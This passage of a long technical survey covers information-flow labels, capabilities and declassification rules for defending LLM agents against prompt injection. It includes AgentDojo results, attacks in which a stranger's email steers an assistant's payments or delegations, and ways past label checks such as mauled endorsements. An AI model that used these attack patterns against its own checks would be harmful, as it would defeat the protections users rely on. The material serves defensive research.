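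This is stronger evidence than a test with stock attacks, because the label check worked even when the attacker completely controlled the subagent, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection was. But the attackers' goals were AgentDojo's five Slack injection tasks, so the test provides little evidence about goals that the policy's writers hadn't considered.

Each model completed between 172 and 245 fewer tasks with policies than without them, a drop of roughly 30% to 45%. The policy also blocks actions based on harmless web pages.

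Without attacks and with policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL completed 13 to 17. The gap with policies on may partly reflect differences between the two systems' policies. The comparison for a single model is also imprecise because there were only 21 tasks, though ELBA's lead was clearer across the 105 pairs with attacks.

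ELBA probably gains from letting the agent look at data before it writes the next piece of code, whereas CaMeL's planner must write all its code in advance. The extra model calls made ELBA about three times as slow. Type errors caused little of this slowdown, since retries took 3.4% of the running time. Only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model never produced code that compiled.

### What the compiler leaves to run time

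"Type-checked" means less than it might seem to in both systems, because each also depends on checks that happen while the program runs.

| Requirement | TACIT | ELBA |
|---|---|---|
| Code uses only the authority it received | Compile time | Compile time |
| A file lies inside the permitted folder | Run time | Run time |
| Secret data reaches only permitted places | Mostly compile time | Run time, by LIO |
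| A value comes from an approved source | No check | Compile time, for abstract types such as `Trusted Bib` |
| Untrusted data did not influence an action | No general check | Run time, by LIO |

TACIT's compiler ensures that code can contact a web host only inside a block that requested network access. TACIT checks at run time whether the host is on the user's list, and it makes the corresponding check for external commands then too. Secrets can leave in a few approved ways. According to Glama, a program may send a `Classified` value to an approved host, for example as a password for a web service, and the reply stays wrapped. Any approved host may therefore receive any secret, not just the one intended for it.

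In ELBA, the division between compile-time and run-time checking depends on which of its types the developer chose. For `Trusted Bib`, the compiler does almost all the checking. With LIO, the compiler only checks that the agent's code uses LIO's operations, and the labels exist only at run time. A program that downloads a web page and then writes to a place reserved for the user's own data therefore type-checks, but LIO stops it when it tries to write.

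A type error occurs before any tool has run, so it has no consequences and the model can correct its code. A label error may come after the program has sent two of three messages. ELBA retries only after type errors.

### A secret file can still need protection from its editor

TACIT's wrapper records that a value is secret but not who wrote it. If the stranger's email reaches the agent as plain text, the agent can write a program that sends money to the account number in it, and the program compiles as long as the agent has the payment capability. No label shows that the agent read the email before writing the code.

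Wrapping a stranger's email, as in the AgentDojo tests, helps even though the email isn't really secret, because the agent then can't read the stranger's instructions. If paying requires a capability, a pure function inside `map` can't pay, so both Redirect and Trigger fail to compile. This works because secret data has the same position in the confidentiality lattice as untrusted data has in the integrity lattice.

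Since public ⊑ secret, any data may flow into a secret file. This rule suits files that only need to be kept private, but it is unsafe for files whose contents other software trusts. For example, `authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that can log in to a computer, is in a folder that TACIT treats as secret by default. An agent's code can wrap any text as `Classified` and write it there, which would let an attacker add a key. Glama notes that the mechanism "protects confidentiality, not integrity". TACIT has a setting that forbids all writing to secret files, but it is off by default.

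## Principals, roles and who may hold a capability

TACIT stops an agent from publishing a secret file. If Ana wants to publish one, the system has to decide whether her permission is enough, and it probably isn't if the file also contains Ben's figures. A label such as "secret" or T can't settle this because it doesn't name anyone. If labels name principals, the system can use those names to decide who may relax a label and which agents receive which tools.

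### A separate policy for each owner

Myers and Liskov designed their decentralized label model for people and programs that don't fully trust one another. A label in this model is a set of policies, and each policy has an owner and the readers whom that owner permits. Suppose Ana's assistant writes a report from Ben's budget, which Ben lets Ana and Carla read, and from Ana's supplier list, which she lets Ben read. The report's label is

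{Ben: Ana, Ben, Carla; Ana: Ana, Ben}

Only people whom every owner permits may read the report, so its effective readers are Ana and Ben. A plain reader set would also list Ana and Ben, but it wouldn't record that only Ana's policy excludes Carla. Ana can admit Carla by changing her own policy, but both Ana and Ben would have to agree to admit Dev, an outside auditor.

The model has two rules for changing a label:

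- Any code may make a label stricter by removing readers or adding owners.
- Code may add readers to an owner's policy, or delete that policy, only if it has the owner's authority.

Each policy can change separately, so a program can use its own secrets in a calculation and lift its own restriction only from the result. Myers and Liskov's example is a statistics package that researchers run on patients' records. The package uses an internal database that its makers want to keep private, and its code removes the makers' policy only from the final answer. The code can't loosen the researchers' policy, so it can't pass the patients' data to anyone else.

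### Groups and roles as principals

Users, groups and roles are principals in this model. An acts-for relation connects them, and p ≽ q means that p may use all of q's authority. Every principal acts for itself, and the relation is transitive. If Ana and Carla both act for a group called Accounts, both can read a file with the policy {Ana: Accounts}. When a new accountant joins, the firm adds one acts-for entry without changing the labels on its files.

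A program may write data to an output channel only if everyone who can read the channel acts for one of the data's effective readers. The assistant may therefore send the Accounts file to Carla's mailbox.

A role is a restricted form of a user's authority. Suppose Ana acts for the roles approver and reader, and she lets her assistant act for reader. The assistant then has the reader role's authority but doesn't act for Ana, so it can't use her approver role. Anyone who can edit the acts-for relation, which records who acts for whom, can change who reads what, so Myers and Liskov restrict access to it. They also label its entries, because these can reveal information.

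### How a compiler checks authority

To check declassification, the compiler needs to know whose authority each piece of code has. The typing judgement becomes

Γ; A; pc ⊢ e : ℓ

where A is the set of principals for whom the code may act at that point. Let L_A be the label that contains a policy with no readers for each of these principals. The rule for declassification is then:

if e : ℓ₁ and ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ ⊔ L_A, then `declassify(e, ℓ₂)` has label ℓ₂ ⊔ pc.

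Adding L_A makes the right-hand side as strict as possible for every owner in A, so those owners' policies can't cause the comparison to fail. Every other owner's policy must still hold in ℓ₂. Relabeling therefore needs the authority of every owner whose policy it loosens.

For the report above, let A = {Ana}. Adding Carla to Ana's policy type-checks because Ben's policy stays the same. Adding Dev to both policies fails because Ben's original policy doesn't include Dev and Ben isn't in A.

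In Jif, an extension of Java based on this model, a programmer marks a class with `authority(Ana)` if its code may use Ana's authority, and marks each method that uses that authority with `where authority(Ana)`. A method marked `where caller(Ana)` instead requires its caller to have Ana's authority. Reviewers can use these clauses to find code that could release Ana's data.

But a clause alone doesn't let code act for Ana, because only a process that already acts for her can grant that right. Myers and Liskov illustrate such a grant with a password checker. Its yes-or-no answer depends on a password database that belongs to the checker, so the client can't read the answer until the procedure removes the checker's policy from it. The procedure first tests whether it has the checker's authority, and uses that authority only to remove the policy. If someone later withdraws the authority, the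 test fails and the answer stays protected. Each answer still reveals a little about a password, and the programmer has to judge whether that is acceptable.

### Roles that change during a task

An agent may work for days, and people can change jobs in that time. *Managing Policy Updates in Security-Typed Languages* (Swamy, Hicks and colleagues, 2006) presents Rx, a language whose labels are roles that belong to particular principals. Rx programs can change these roles and react to changes while they run.

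Checking each step against the current policy isn't enough when the policy can change. Suppose that on Monday payroll data may flow into Accounts files. On Tuesday the firm withdraws that permission and lets auditors read Accounts files. An agent that copied payroll data into an Accounts file on Monday could send the file to Dev, an auditor, on Tuesday. Each step obeys that day's policy, but neither policy allows payroll data to reach an auditor.

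Swamy and colleagues call this a transitive flow. Rx prevents it with transactions, which group steps so that a policy change can't produce an illegal flow partway through. Transactions seem less suitable for an agent's external actions, because a program can undo a change to a variable but not an email it has already sent.

The list of role members can also be confidential. If an agent behaves differently when Dev is an auditor, an observer can learn Dev's role. Rx has a metapolicy for such flows. *A Trust Management Approach for Flexible Policy Management in Security-Typed Languages* (2008) nevertheless argues that some of Rx's design choices violate privacy and autonomy requirements.

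### The right to add a tag and the right to remove it

Flume, which adds label tracking to ordinary operating-system processes, represents authority with capabilities. A process's secrecy label S is a set of tags. Each tag t has two capabilities, t⁺ for adding it to a label and t⁻ for removing it. A process may change its label from S to S′ if it holds

t⁺ for every tag in S′ but not in S, and t⁻ for every tag in S but not in S′.

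Suppose the payroll has the tag `pay`. If Ana's reader agent holds `pay⁺` but not `pay⁻`, it can add the tag, read the salaries and write a summary. It can then send the summary only to processes that also have the tag. Ana could give `pay⁻` to a small release program that checks each summary before it leaves the firm.

For integrity tags, unlike secrecy tags, the risky operation is adding the tag. A tag such as `approved` means that someone has vouched for the data, so adding it endorses the data, while removing it is harmless. Any agent may therefore hold `approved⁻`, but only the approver should hold `approved⁺`.

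LIO can use disjunction category labels, or DC labels, in which authority is also a value. A DC label ⟨S, I⟩ consists of two logical formulas over principals, one for secrecy and one for integrity. The secrecy formula Ana ∨ Carla means that either may read the data alone, while Ana ∧ Ben means that releasing it needs both. Data may flow from ⟨S₁, I₁⟩ to ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ if S₂ implies S₁ and I₁ implies I₂. A program that holds privilege P has to meet only the weaker conditions

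S₂ ∧ P ⇒ S₁ and I₁ ∧ P ⇒ I₂.

For example, data with secrecy Ana ∧ Ben can't normally flow to a place with secrecy Ben, because Ben doesn't imply Ana ∧ Ben. It can when P = Ana, because Ben ∧ Ana implies Ana ∧ Ben. Making the data public would need P = Ana ∧ Ben.

The same privilege also applies to integrity. If a sink requires data that Ana vouches for, a program with P = Ana can pass it the stranger's account number, because stranger ∧ Ana implies Ana. Code that needs Ana's privilege only to release a document can therefore also endorse a payment in her name. With Flume's separate capabilities, Ana could let the code release the document without letting it endorse payments.

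Eggert and van der Meyden (2018), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, proved that a simple capability system modeled on Flume enforces a matching policy that changes as capabilities move. They also found that a changing policy can have two meanings, depending on whether its permissions or its prohibitions take priority. The two meanings agree exactly when the policy satisfies a condition on what each agent may know about it.

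### Delegations that an attacker can influence

These systems assume the acts-for relation is fixed, but people and programs often change it. In *Flow-Limited Authorization*, Arden, Liu and Myers described attacks that exploit these changes without calling a declassification function.

Suppose the firm owns its trade secrets and lets staff read them, so their label is {Firm: Staff}. Ben acts for Staff. If Ben adds an entry that lets a rival company act for Ben, the rival also acts for Staff, because the relation is transitive. The label then permits the firm's own software to send the secrets to the rival. Arden and colleagues call this a delegation loophole. The result is the same if Ben is honest but instructions injected into an email cause Ben's assistant to add the rival as a delegate.

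In a poaching attack, Ben copies the client list from {Firm: Staff} to {Firm: Ben}, which counts as making the label stricter. The firm later dismisses Ben and removes the entry that let him act for Staff, but the copy's label still names him as a reader.

According to Arden and colleagues, almost all earlier systems with decentralized labels have some degree of vulnerability to such attacks, including Jif and Flume. Their own model, FLAM, gives each delegation a label recording who could have influenced it and who may learn of it. A judgement that p acts for q can justify relabeling q's data only under these conditions:

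- Every delegation used in the proof has enough integrity to speak for q.
- The pc of the program that asks for the relabeling also has enough integrity.
- p is trustworthy enough to enforce q's confidentiality afterwards.

Ben's delegation to the rival has only Ben's integrity, so it can't justify releasing the firm's data. The poaching attack fails because Ben influenced the decision to copy the list. Earlier work on robust declassification put similar limits on deliberate releases, and FLAM extends them to any relabeling that depends on who trusts whom.

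FLAM also lets a firm refer to Ben without accepting all of Ben's delegations. The principal Firm:Ben represents Ben within the firm, and the firm decides which of Ben's delegations apply to that principal.

Checking authority can also leak data. If a program queries another company's server about a delegation only when a secret value is true, the query reveals that value to the server. FLAM therefore labels each query and sends it only to servers allowed to receive its contents.

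Arden and colleagues checked their main proofs in Coq. The proofs establish robust authorization, meaning that attackers can't influence authorization decisions or learn confidential trust relationships. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2020) notes that robust authorization is not a noninterference guarantee. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) builds a type system on the model and uses the program-counter label (pc) to control changes to delegations. Such rules would prevent a stranger's email from causing an assistant to add a delegate.

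### Three controls and the confused deputy

Even with a sound acts-for relation, an agent can use its authority for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account. At the timesharing company Tymshare, users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing file. One user named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

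The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. The company added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, with the compiler holding one for the statistics file and the user supplying another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to write there.

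Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, showed that capabilities solve only part of the confused deputy problem. Capabilities stop an attacker from naming a forbidden resource, but not from influencing what a program does with a capability the program already holds. The paper defines a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every resource the attacker wants to change, either the attacker has no influence on the resource's final contents or the attacker could have written those contents directly.

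Two programs from the typing rules show the difference. Redirect pays an account number from the stranger's email. Trigger pays a genuine supplier if the email contains "final reminder". In a third attack, Overreach, Ben types a payment request into an assistant that may only read mail. The system counts Ben as a trusted writer, but he may not approve payments.

| Attack | Roles alone | Capabilities alone, one per payee | Labels alone |
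|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Trigger | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Overreach | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |

A role check only asks whether the caller may make payments. Ana's assistant may, so Redirect and Trigger both succeed.

Capabilities block Redirect if each one permits payments to a single supplier, because the email contains an account number but no capability. Trigger still succeeds because the assistant already holds the capability to pay the supplier. If the assistant instead holds one general capability for the bank, Redirect succeeds too.

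Labels block Redirect because untrusted data chose the account, and Trigger because untrusted data decided whether to pay. Overreach succeeds because everything in Ben's request has label T. A payment tool could prevent this by requiring every possible writer to act for the approver role. This check would also catch a variant that roles and capabilities miss, in which Ben emails the request to Ana's assistant.

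Rajani and colleagues proved that full provenance tracking, including the pc label that tracks influence on control flow, prevents every confused deputy attack in their small language. It also stops some programs that no attacker can influence.

### A rule that combines all three

The following rule for sending email is an illustration assembled from the systems above, and none of them uses it in exactly this form. Agent a may run `send(h, to, body)` if:

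1. a's role grants the right to send mail, and a holds the capability h;
2. pc = T and to : T;
3. the recipient `to` is a permitted reader of `body`.

In this rule, T means that everyone who could have influenced a value may choose recipients for Ana's mail. The message body can be untrusted, since Ana may want to forward a stranger's message. A complete version would also require that the recipient be allowed to read the data behind pc, because receiving a message can reveal why the agent sent it.

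Suppose Ana divides the work like this:

| Principal | Capabilities | What it reads | Labels it may relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, the user | All, and she may grant them | Her own mail | Her own policies |
| Planner | Fetch mail, call the reader and the mailer | Ana's request | None |
| Quarantined reader | None | The text of emails | None |
| Mailer | Send mail | The recipient's address | None |

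Ana asks for a summary of Ben's budget email to be sent to Carla. The planner has the reader write the summary, then passes it to the mailer without reading it, along with Carla's address from Ana's contacts. The mailer has the required role and capability. Ana's request alone determined the recipient and the decision to send, so both have label T. Ben also permits Carla to read the budget, so the mailer sends the summary.

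Small changes to the task make the rule refuse:

| Attempt | Why the rule refuses |
|---|---|
| The reader obeys hidden text and tries to send mail | It has no capability for sending |
| The planner tries to send the summary itself | Its role doesn't grant the right to send |
| The mailer replies to an address found in the stranger's email | The recipient has label U |
| The mailer writes to Carla only if the stranger's email contains "urgent" | pc = U |
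| The mailer sends the summary to Dev, whose address Ana typed | Ben's policy doesn't permit Dev |

In the last case Ana's wishes aren't enough, because Ben owns the policy on the budget. A firm that finds this too strict could own the policies on work documents itself and give a few people a role that lets them release the documents. The rule also blocks some legitimate work. For example, if the sender is a real customer, Ana may want the mailer to reply to the address in the email.

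### Where the token analogy fails

The combined rule treats labels and capabilities as separate, but Garby and colleagues suggest that a capability is a kind of label, which they read as a token with trusted integrity. A sink requires the token by checking its label, and a program grants one by labeling a source as trusted or by endorsing a value. The `Trusted Account` type fits this description because only a ledger lookup can create a value of that type.

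The analogy works less well with only T and U. Every constant in a program is trusted, so a program could write its own token. A token for sending mail would also permit payments. Preventing both problems requires a separate principal for each resource and control over who can apply that principal's label.

Capabilities can also expire after one use, or their issuer can withdraw them. An ordinary label has neither property, because using a trusted value doesn't make it untrusted. Like `Trusted Account`, a token doesn't stop Trigger, so the sink still has to check pc.

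### How agent systems assign authority

The simplest design never gives the agent the authority to reveal secrets. Odersky and colleagues describe a version of TACIT's `Classified` wrapper in which a function called `reveal` returns the hidden contents only to code that has a `CanAccess` capability. A user with suitable clearance can hold this capability, but the agent never receives it and can't construct it, even if its model is fully cooperating with an attacker.

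Agent libOS (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, grants narrower permissions. It is designed so that an agent can acquire new tools without acquiring new authority over existing resources. For every operation, the agent needs a capability, the operation must be within the limits of the current task, and either a fixed policy or a person must allow it. A person's approval can't make up for a missing capability.

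If the operation sends data out, the runtime also compares the data's labels with what the recipient may receive. For sensitive data, it can prompt a person to approve a release, which covers one agent, one recipient, one exact payload and specific versions of the source files. If the agent changes the message after approval, the release no longer applies. Each release allows only one successful send.

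Data keeps its labels after a release, so sending it again requires a new release. A release also can't make untrusted data acceptable where an operation requires trusted data. Permanently lowering an object's label requires a separate capability for that object, which the memory tools that the runtime gives the model can't request.

In Zhang's tests, Agent libOS completed all 33 tasks and passed the safety checks on each. Zhang reports rates of 0 out of 119 for both unauthorized effects and wrongful refusals. These were tests of the runtime on prepared tasks, and Zhang doesn't claim a general noninterference theorem.

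An agent without a tool can ask another agent that has it, which gives the confused deputy problem another route in groups of agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request needs, including a message from one agent to another. That minimum is hard to know in advance, so the paper's system, SEAgent, enforces mandatory access control, with fixed policies that agents can't override. It assigns security attributes to every agent, tool and database, and records the calls and messages between them in a graph. A policy can then match a whole path, such as an untrusted agent messaging a trusted one that opens a door, and allow it, block it or ask the user.

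SEAgent blocked every attack in the benchmarks that Ji and colleagues used, including confused deputy attacks, and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The result depends on correct attributes, and Ji and colleagues assume the tools come from a trusted supplier.

### Passing authority on and taking it back

When an agent delegates work, the usual rule is that the recipient gets no more authority than the sender. ELBA and TACIT enforce this by type-checking, and Agent libOS enforces it at run time. In Agent libOS, messages between agents also keep their labels, so an agent can't remove a restriction by sending data to a subagent and getting it back.

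Agents on different companies' servers can't rely on a shared compiler or runtime. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that use signed tokens instead. An agent can add restrictions to such a token before passing it on, and cryptography prevents later holders from removing them. But some of these systems use a model to choose the token's initial scope, and if that scope is too broad, every later restriction is applied to a token that already permits too much.

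Taking authority back is harder because one agent may have received it from several others. If Ana and Carla both let the mailer send for Accounts, Ana's withdrawal shouldn't cancel Carla's permission. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, handles this by treating delegations as edges in a graph. When someone removes an edge, an agent keeps its access as long as another independent path still authorizes it.

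Restoring saved state can also bring back old permissions. If Ana withdraws the mailer's capability on Tuesday and someone restores Monday's checkpoint, the mailer would regain the capability unless the system checks for this. Agent libOS compares a checkpoint's permissions with the current ones and keeps only those that are still valid.

None of this recalls information that has already left. A subagent may keep working after its parent changes plans. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can remain after access to its source ends. A label can limit where the cached result goes next if the subagent runs on a system that checks labels.

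## When declassification and endorsement are safe

Authority checks restrict who may relabel data, but an attacker can still influence whoever holds that authority. Suppose Ana may publish the firm's files and has delegated that right to her assistant. If a stranger's email persuades the assistant to publish the payroll, every authority check will pass because the assistant has the right to publish it.

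Banning all relabelling would avoid this, but the resulting strict noninterference would forbid ordinary work. A login page has to show visitors whether their password was right. Even the answer "wrong" rules out one password, so a secret has affected a public output. To satisfy noninterference, the page would have to give the same answer whether or not the password was right. Strict noninterference for integrity also blocks ordinary work. For example, the mailer's rule stops Ana's assistant from replying to the address in a customer's email.

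Language designers therefore added deliberate exceptions. Declassification lowers a value's secrecy label, and endorsement relabels an untrusted value as trusted. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes the resulting difficulty of defining what security a program still has once it uses them.

### What, who, where and when

A survey by Sabelfeld and Sands sorts the ways of controlling a release by four questions. For Ana's payroll, they might have these answers:

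- What: the program may release the total of the salaries, but no single salary.
- Who: the release happens on Ana's behalf and not on a stranger's.
- Where: only one reviewed function may release anything.
- When: nothing leaves before the annual accounts are final.

Declassification that is safe in one respect can still be unsafe in another. For example, a reviewed function could release only the total, after the accounts are final, but do so because a stranger asked for it by email.

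The decentralized label model uses access control to decide who may release information. Robust declassification is stricter and requires that an attacker not even influence a release. Zdancewic and Myers introduced the idea in 2001 for abstract systems of states and transitions. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic later turned it into typing rules for a programming language in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*.

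### Robust declassification

The definition starts with what the attacker can read and what they can change. In Ana's case, the stranger can read public data and change untrusted data.

| Label | Can the stranger read it? | Can the stranger change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted-public | Yes | No |
| Trusted-secret | No | No |
| Untrusted-public | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted-secret | No | Yes |

A stranger may be able to make a program copy a secret into a variable without seeing the secret, as in the last row.

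Myers and colleagues write a program as c[•], where • marks holes that the attacker may fill with code. In the basic version, that code may read and write only untrusted-public data and may not declassify anything. The attacker can therefore learn a secret only by exploiting releases in the trusted part of the program. For an agent, filling a hole could represent choosing the text of an email.

Now take any two attacks a and a′, and any two memories μ and ν. The program is robust if

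whenever c[a] looks the same to the attacker from μ and from ν, c[a′] does too.

If an attacker can't tell two secrets apart using one attack, they can't do so using any other. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches, so reviewers only have to judge the releases that happen when the attacker does nothing.

The definition ignores attacks that merely make the program hang. Askarov and Myers pointed out in 2010 that any program that never terminates automatically satisfies a definition of this kind, even if it leaks secrets as it runs. Such definitions therefore can't describe the security of a server, or presumably of an assistant that runs all day.

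To enforce robustness, the compiler accepts `x := declassify(e)` only under these conditions:

1. pc is trusted, so the attacker can't influence whether the release happens.
2. e is trusted, so the attacker can't influence what the program releases.
3. The new label, joined with pc, may flow to x. The new label may lower e's secrecy but must keep its integrity.

Suppose `payroll` is trusted-secret, and `approved` is a trusted-public variable that records Ana's answer to a question on her screen. This program type-checks:

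```
total := sum(payroll);
if approved then report := declassify(total) else skip
```

The total is trusted-secret, pc is trusted-public inside the branch, and `report` can be trusted-public. The next program takes a name from the stranger's email:

```
name := find_name(body);
report := declassify(salary(payroll, name))
```

Now suppose `report` is untrusted-public, so the assignment itself causes no error. The release always runs, so pc is trusted. But the salary is untrusted-secret because it depends on `name`, and the compiler rejects the program.

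Let μ and ν be two payrolls that differ only in Ben's salary, which is 52,000 euros in μ and 58,000 in ν. An email naming Carla produces the same report from both, while an email naming Ben produces different reports. Because one attack can distinguish the payrolls and another can't, the program isn't robust under the definition. An earlier type system by Zdancewic required only a trusted pc and accepted programs of this kind.

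Replacing `approved` in the first program with `contains(body, "audit")` fails too, because the email would then decide whether the total leaves the firm.

Myers and colleagues proved that every program that type-checks is robust. They also proved that declassification preserves the integrity guarantee, so releasing secrets never lets untrusted data flow into trusted variables.

The typing rule also stops an attacker from using a login check to test for other secrets. A password checker hashes the visitor's guess, declassifies the hash and compares it with a stored hash. An attacker could hash another secret number x, present the result as a stored password hash, and try to log in with the guess y. A successful login reveals that x = y. The compiler rejects this program because y is untrusted and the checker declassifies a value computed from it. According to Myers and colleagues, many approaches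 that ignore where data came from accept this attack.

Robustness doesn't cover what the program releases, though. A program that publishes the whole payroll every Monday is robust, since no attacker influences it.

### When the attacker may choose

Sometimes the attacker ought to have some influence. A real login page takes guesses from anyone. Myers and colleagues describe a business that sells information and lets untrusted customers choose which item to buy. The choice affects what the program releases, so the program isn't robust, but the seller doesn't mind as long as the customer pays. The program can record this with an endorsement:

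```
choice := endorse(pick);
if choice = 1 then out := declassify(item1)
  else out := declassify(item2)
```

Myers and colleagues define the security that remains after endorsement as qualified robustness. They treat `endorse` as if it returned an arbitrary value, regardless of what the attacker supplied, and require the resulting program to be robust. The attacker may then influence releases only through endorsed values. An endorsement into a trusted variable also needs a trusted pc, since otherwise the attacker could control a release by deciding whether the endorsement happens.

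A program can satisfy qualified robustness and still let an attacker choose which secret it releases. If the payroll program's first line becomes `name := endorse(find_name(body))`, the program type-checks and satisfies qualified robustness, but the stranger can read any salary by naming the employee. The definition treats the endorsed `name` as if it could be anything, so the program could release Ben's salary under every attack, and no attack gains an advantage over another.

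Before endorsing a value, a reviewer should therefore ask whether every value the attacker could supply would be acceptable. The information seller can probably accept them all, but Ana clearly can't.

### Endorsing what the writer could not read

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, found that earlier languages limited declassification but not the secrecy of endorsed data. Three of their examples type-check in those languages but are insecure.

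The simplest is a password checker that labels guesses untrusted-secret, which seems prudent:

1. The checker endorses the guess, compares it with the password and declassifies the answer.
2. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere passes the password itself to the checker as the guess. This type-checks, because trusted-secret data may flow to an untrusted-secret variable.
3. The checker reports a match, and an attacker who doesn't know the password gets in.

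In their second example, Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Each bid has a label that prevents anyone from reading it unless both bidders agree. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but his code can set `bob_bid := alice_bid + 1` because both variables have the same secrecy. The auctioneer then endorses both bids and announces the result, so Bob wins by 1 whatever Alice bids.

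The last example, which Cecchetti and colleagues take from Wittbold and Johnson, leaks a bit through encryption. A program picks a random secret bit x and sends it to an agent H, which may handle secrets. H replies with y, and the program publishes x ⊕ y, where ⊕ is exclusive or. (For simplicity, y is a single bit here.) Since x is random, it should hide y. But H can reply with z ⊕ x, where z is some other secret bit, and the program then publishes

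x ⊕ (z ⊕ x) = z.

In each case the program endorses data that its supposed author couldn't have read. Cecchetti and colleagues call writing such data an opaque write, and they permit only transparent endorsement, in which the writers of the data could also read it. For an endorsement from label ℓ′ to label ℓ, the main condition is

ℓ′^← ⊑ ℓ^← ⊔ ∇((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)^→).

Here ← selects the integrity part of a label, → selects the secrecy part, and ∇ converts a secrecy level into the integrity needed to handle it. More secret data must therefore already come from a more trustworthy source. Joining in pc applies the same test to whatever determined whether the endorsement happens.

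With only four labels, relabelling can then do just two things:

- `declassify` turns trusted-secret data into trusted-public data.
- `endorse` turns untrusted-public data into trusted-public data.

Data that is both untrusted and secret can be neither declassified nor endorsed. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that such data always satisfies noninterference, even when the program relabels other data. They call the combined property nonmalleable information flow, after nonmalleable encryption, in which an attacker can't turn one encrypted message into a related one.

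The repairs make data less secret, which can seem backwards. If the password checker labels guesses untrusted-public, no code can copy the password into a guess. In the auction, each bid gets a label that code can relax only with that bidder's permission. The compiler then rejects code that sets Bob's bid to Alice's plus 1, because it would move Alice's secret into Bob's variable. The encryption program fails to type-check because H's reply is untrusted-secret.

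The same restriction would be important for Ana's assistant. Suppose a quarantined model reads the stranger's email and Ben's confidential budget in one prompt. Its reply is untrusted-secret. Even a harmless-looking payment reference from the reply might contain Ben's figures, because the stranger could have used the email to instruct the model to put them there. Under the nonmalleable rules, the program can neither endorse the reference nor send it to the stranger. To get a usable reference, the program has to give the model only the email.

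Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, criticise the 2017 definition because it refers to relabelling events inside the program, so it depends on how somebody wrote the code as well as on what the code does. They borrow a definition from cryptography that compares two kinds of attacker. Real attackers can "maul", which means changing untrusted data as a function of data they can't see. Ideal attackers can't. A program p is secure if

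for every real attacker A there is an ideal attacker B such that p behaves the same with A as with B.

The insecure auction fails this test. If Bob can maul Alice's bid, he outbids her by 1 whether she bids 100 or 200. Without mauling, he has to choose his bid before knowing hers, and no single number is exactly 1 more than both 100 and 200.

Kanniwadi and Myers also proved that, for programs that pass their type checker, a powerful attacker can achieve no more than an attacker confined to the relabelling statements. They checked the proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq). The result supports reviewers' common habit of searching a program for `declassify` and `endorse` and concentrating on those lines.

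### Endorsement in LLMBDA

LLMBDA's main noninterference theorem leaves out programs that use `endorse`. Garby and colleagues proved a separate theorem for those. The expression `endorse ℓ v` takes a target label ℓ and a value v, and its result has the label

pc ⊔ ⟨integrity of ℓ, secrecy of v⟩.

If the target and pc are both trusted-public, an untrusted-secret value becomes trusted-secret. It stays secret because the rule does not use the secrecy half of the target.

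`endorse` cannot return a value more trusted than the pc, so under an untrusted pc its result is still untrusted. If the stranger's email leads a model to write code containing `endorse`, that code runs under the conversation's label, U, and the values it endorses are still untrusted.

The theorem covers an observer who looks only at the secrecy half of each label. For that observer, LLMBDA's probabilistic noninterference still holds, whatever the attacker writes and however often the program endorses data. Myers and colleagues had proved a similar result for programs that endorse but never declassify. The condition matters because LLMBDA's `endorse` accepts untrusted-secret data, which Cecchetti and colleagues forbid. Endorsing such data doesn't harm secrecy as long as nothing declassifies the result later. An agent language with both operations would need something like the nonmalleable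 rules.

### Endorsing a choice from a short list

Endorsement is safer when the endorsed value can carry only a little information from the attacker. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category and uses it as the subject line of a reply. With n categories, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits.

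| Endorsed value | n | log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or don't pay | 2 | 1 |
| One of four categories | 4 | 2 |
| One of 32 suppliers in the ledger | 32 | 5 |
| Any ten-digit account number | 10¹⁰ | about 33.2 |

The limit applies to each endorsement separately. If a program stored and recombined the categories of a hundred emails, each sorted into one of four, they could carry 200 bits, enough for six account numbers. The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm, because Trigger needs only one bit to make Ana pay a genuine supplier at the wrong time.

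Testing whether an untrusted value is on the list raises pc to U, and an endorsement inside that branch has no effect. Garby and colleagues' `bounded_endorse` therefore endorses a copy of the value first, then tests the copy. If the copy is on the list, the function returns it. Otherwise it returns the original value, which is still untrusted, so the payment tool will reject it. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the log₂ n bound to future work. Costa and colleagues apply the same reasoning to model outputs of restricted types.

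### Endorsing a value for one tool

An unfamiliar account number isn't on any short list, so somebody has to check it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts this check between an agent and its long-term memory, where a planted instruction can remain until a later session. The main model sees only an opaque handle for text from outside. Before such a value can reach a sensitive tool, the system displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or a verifying model then approves or refuses it, and approval endorses those exact bytes for the named tool.

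Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design and checked the single-user core in Lean:

- Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user approved for that tool.
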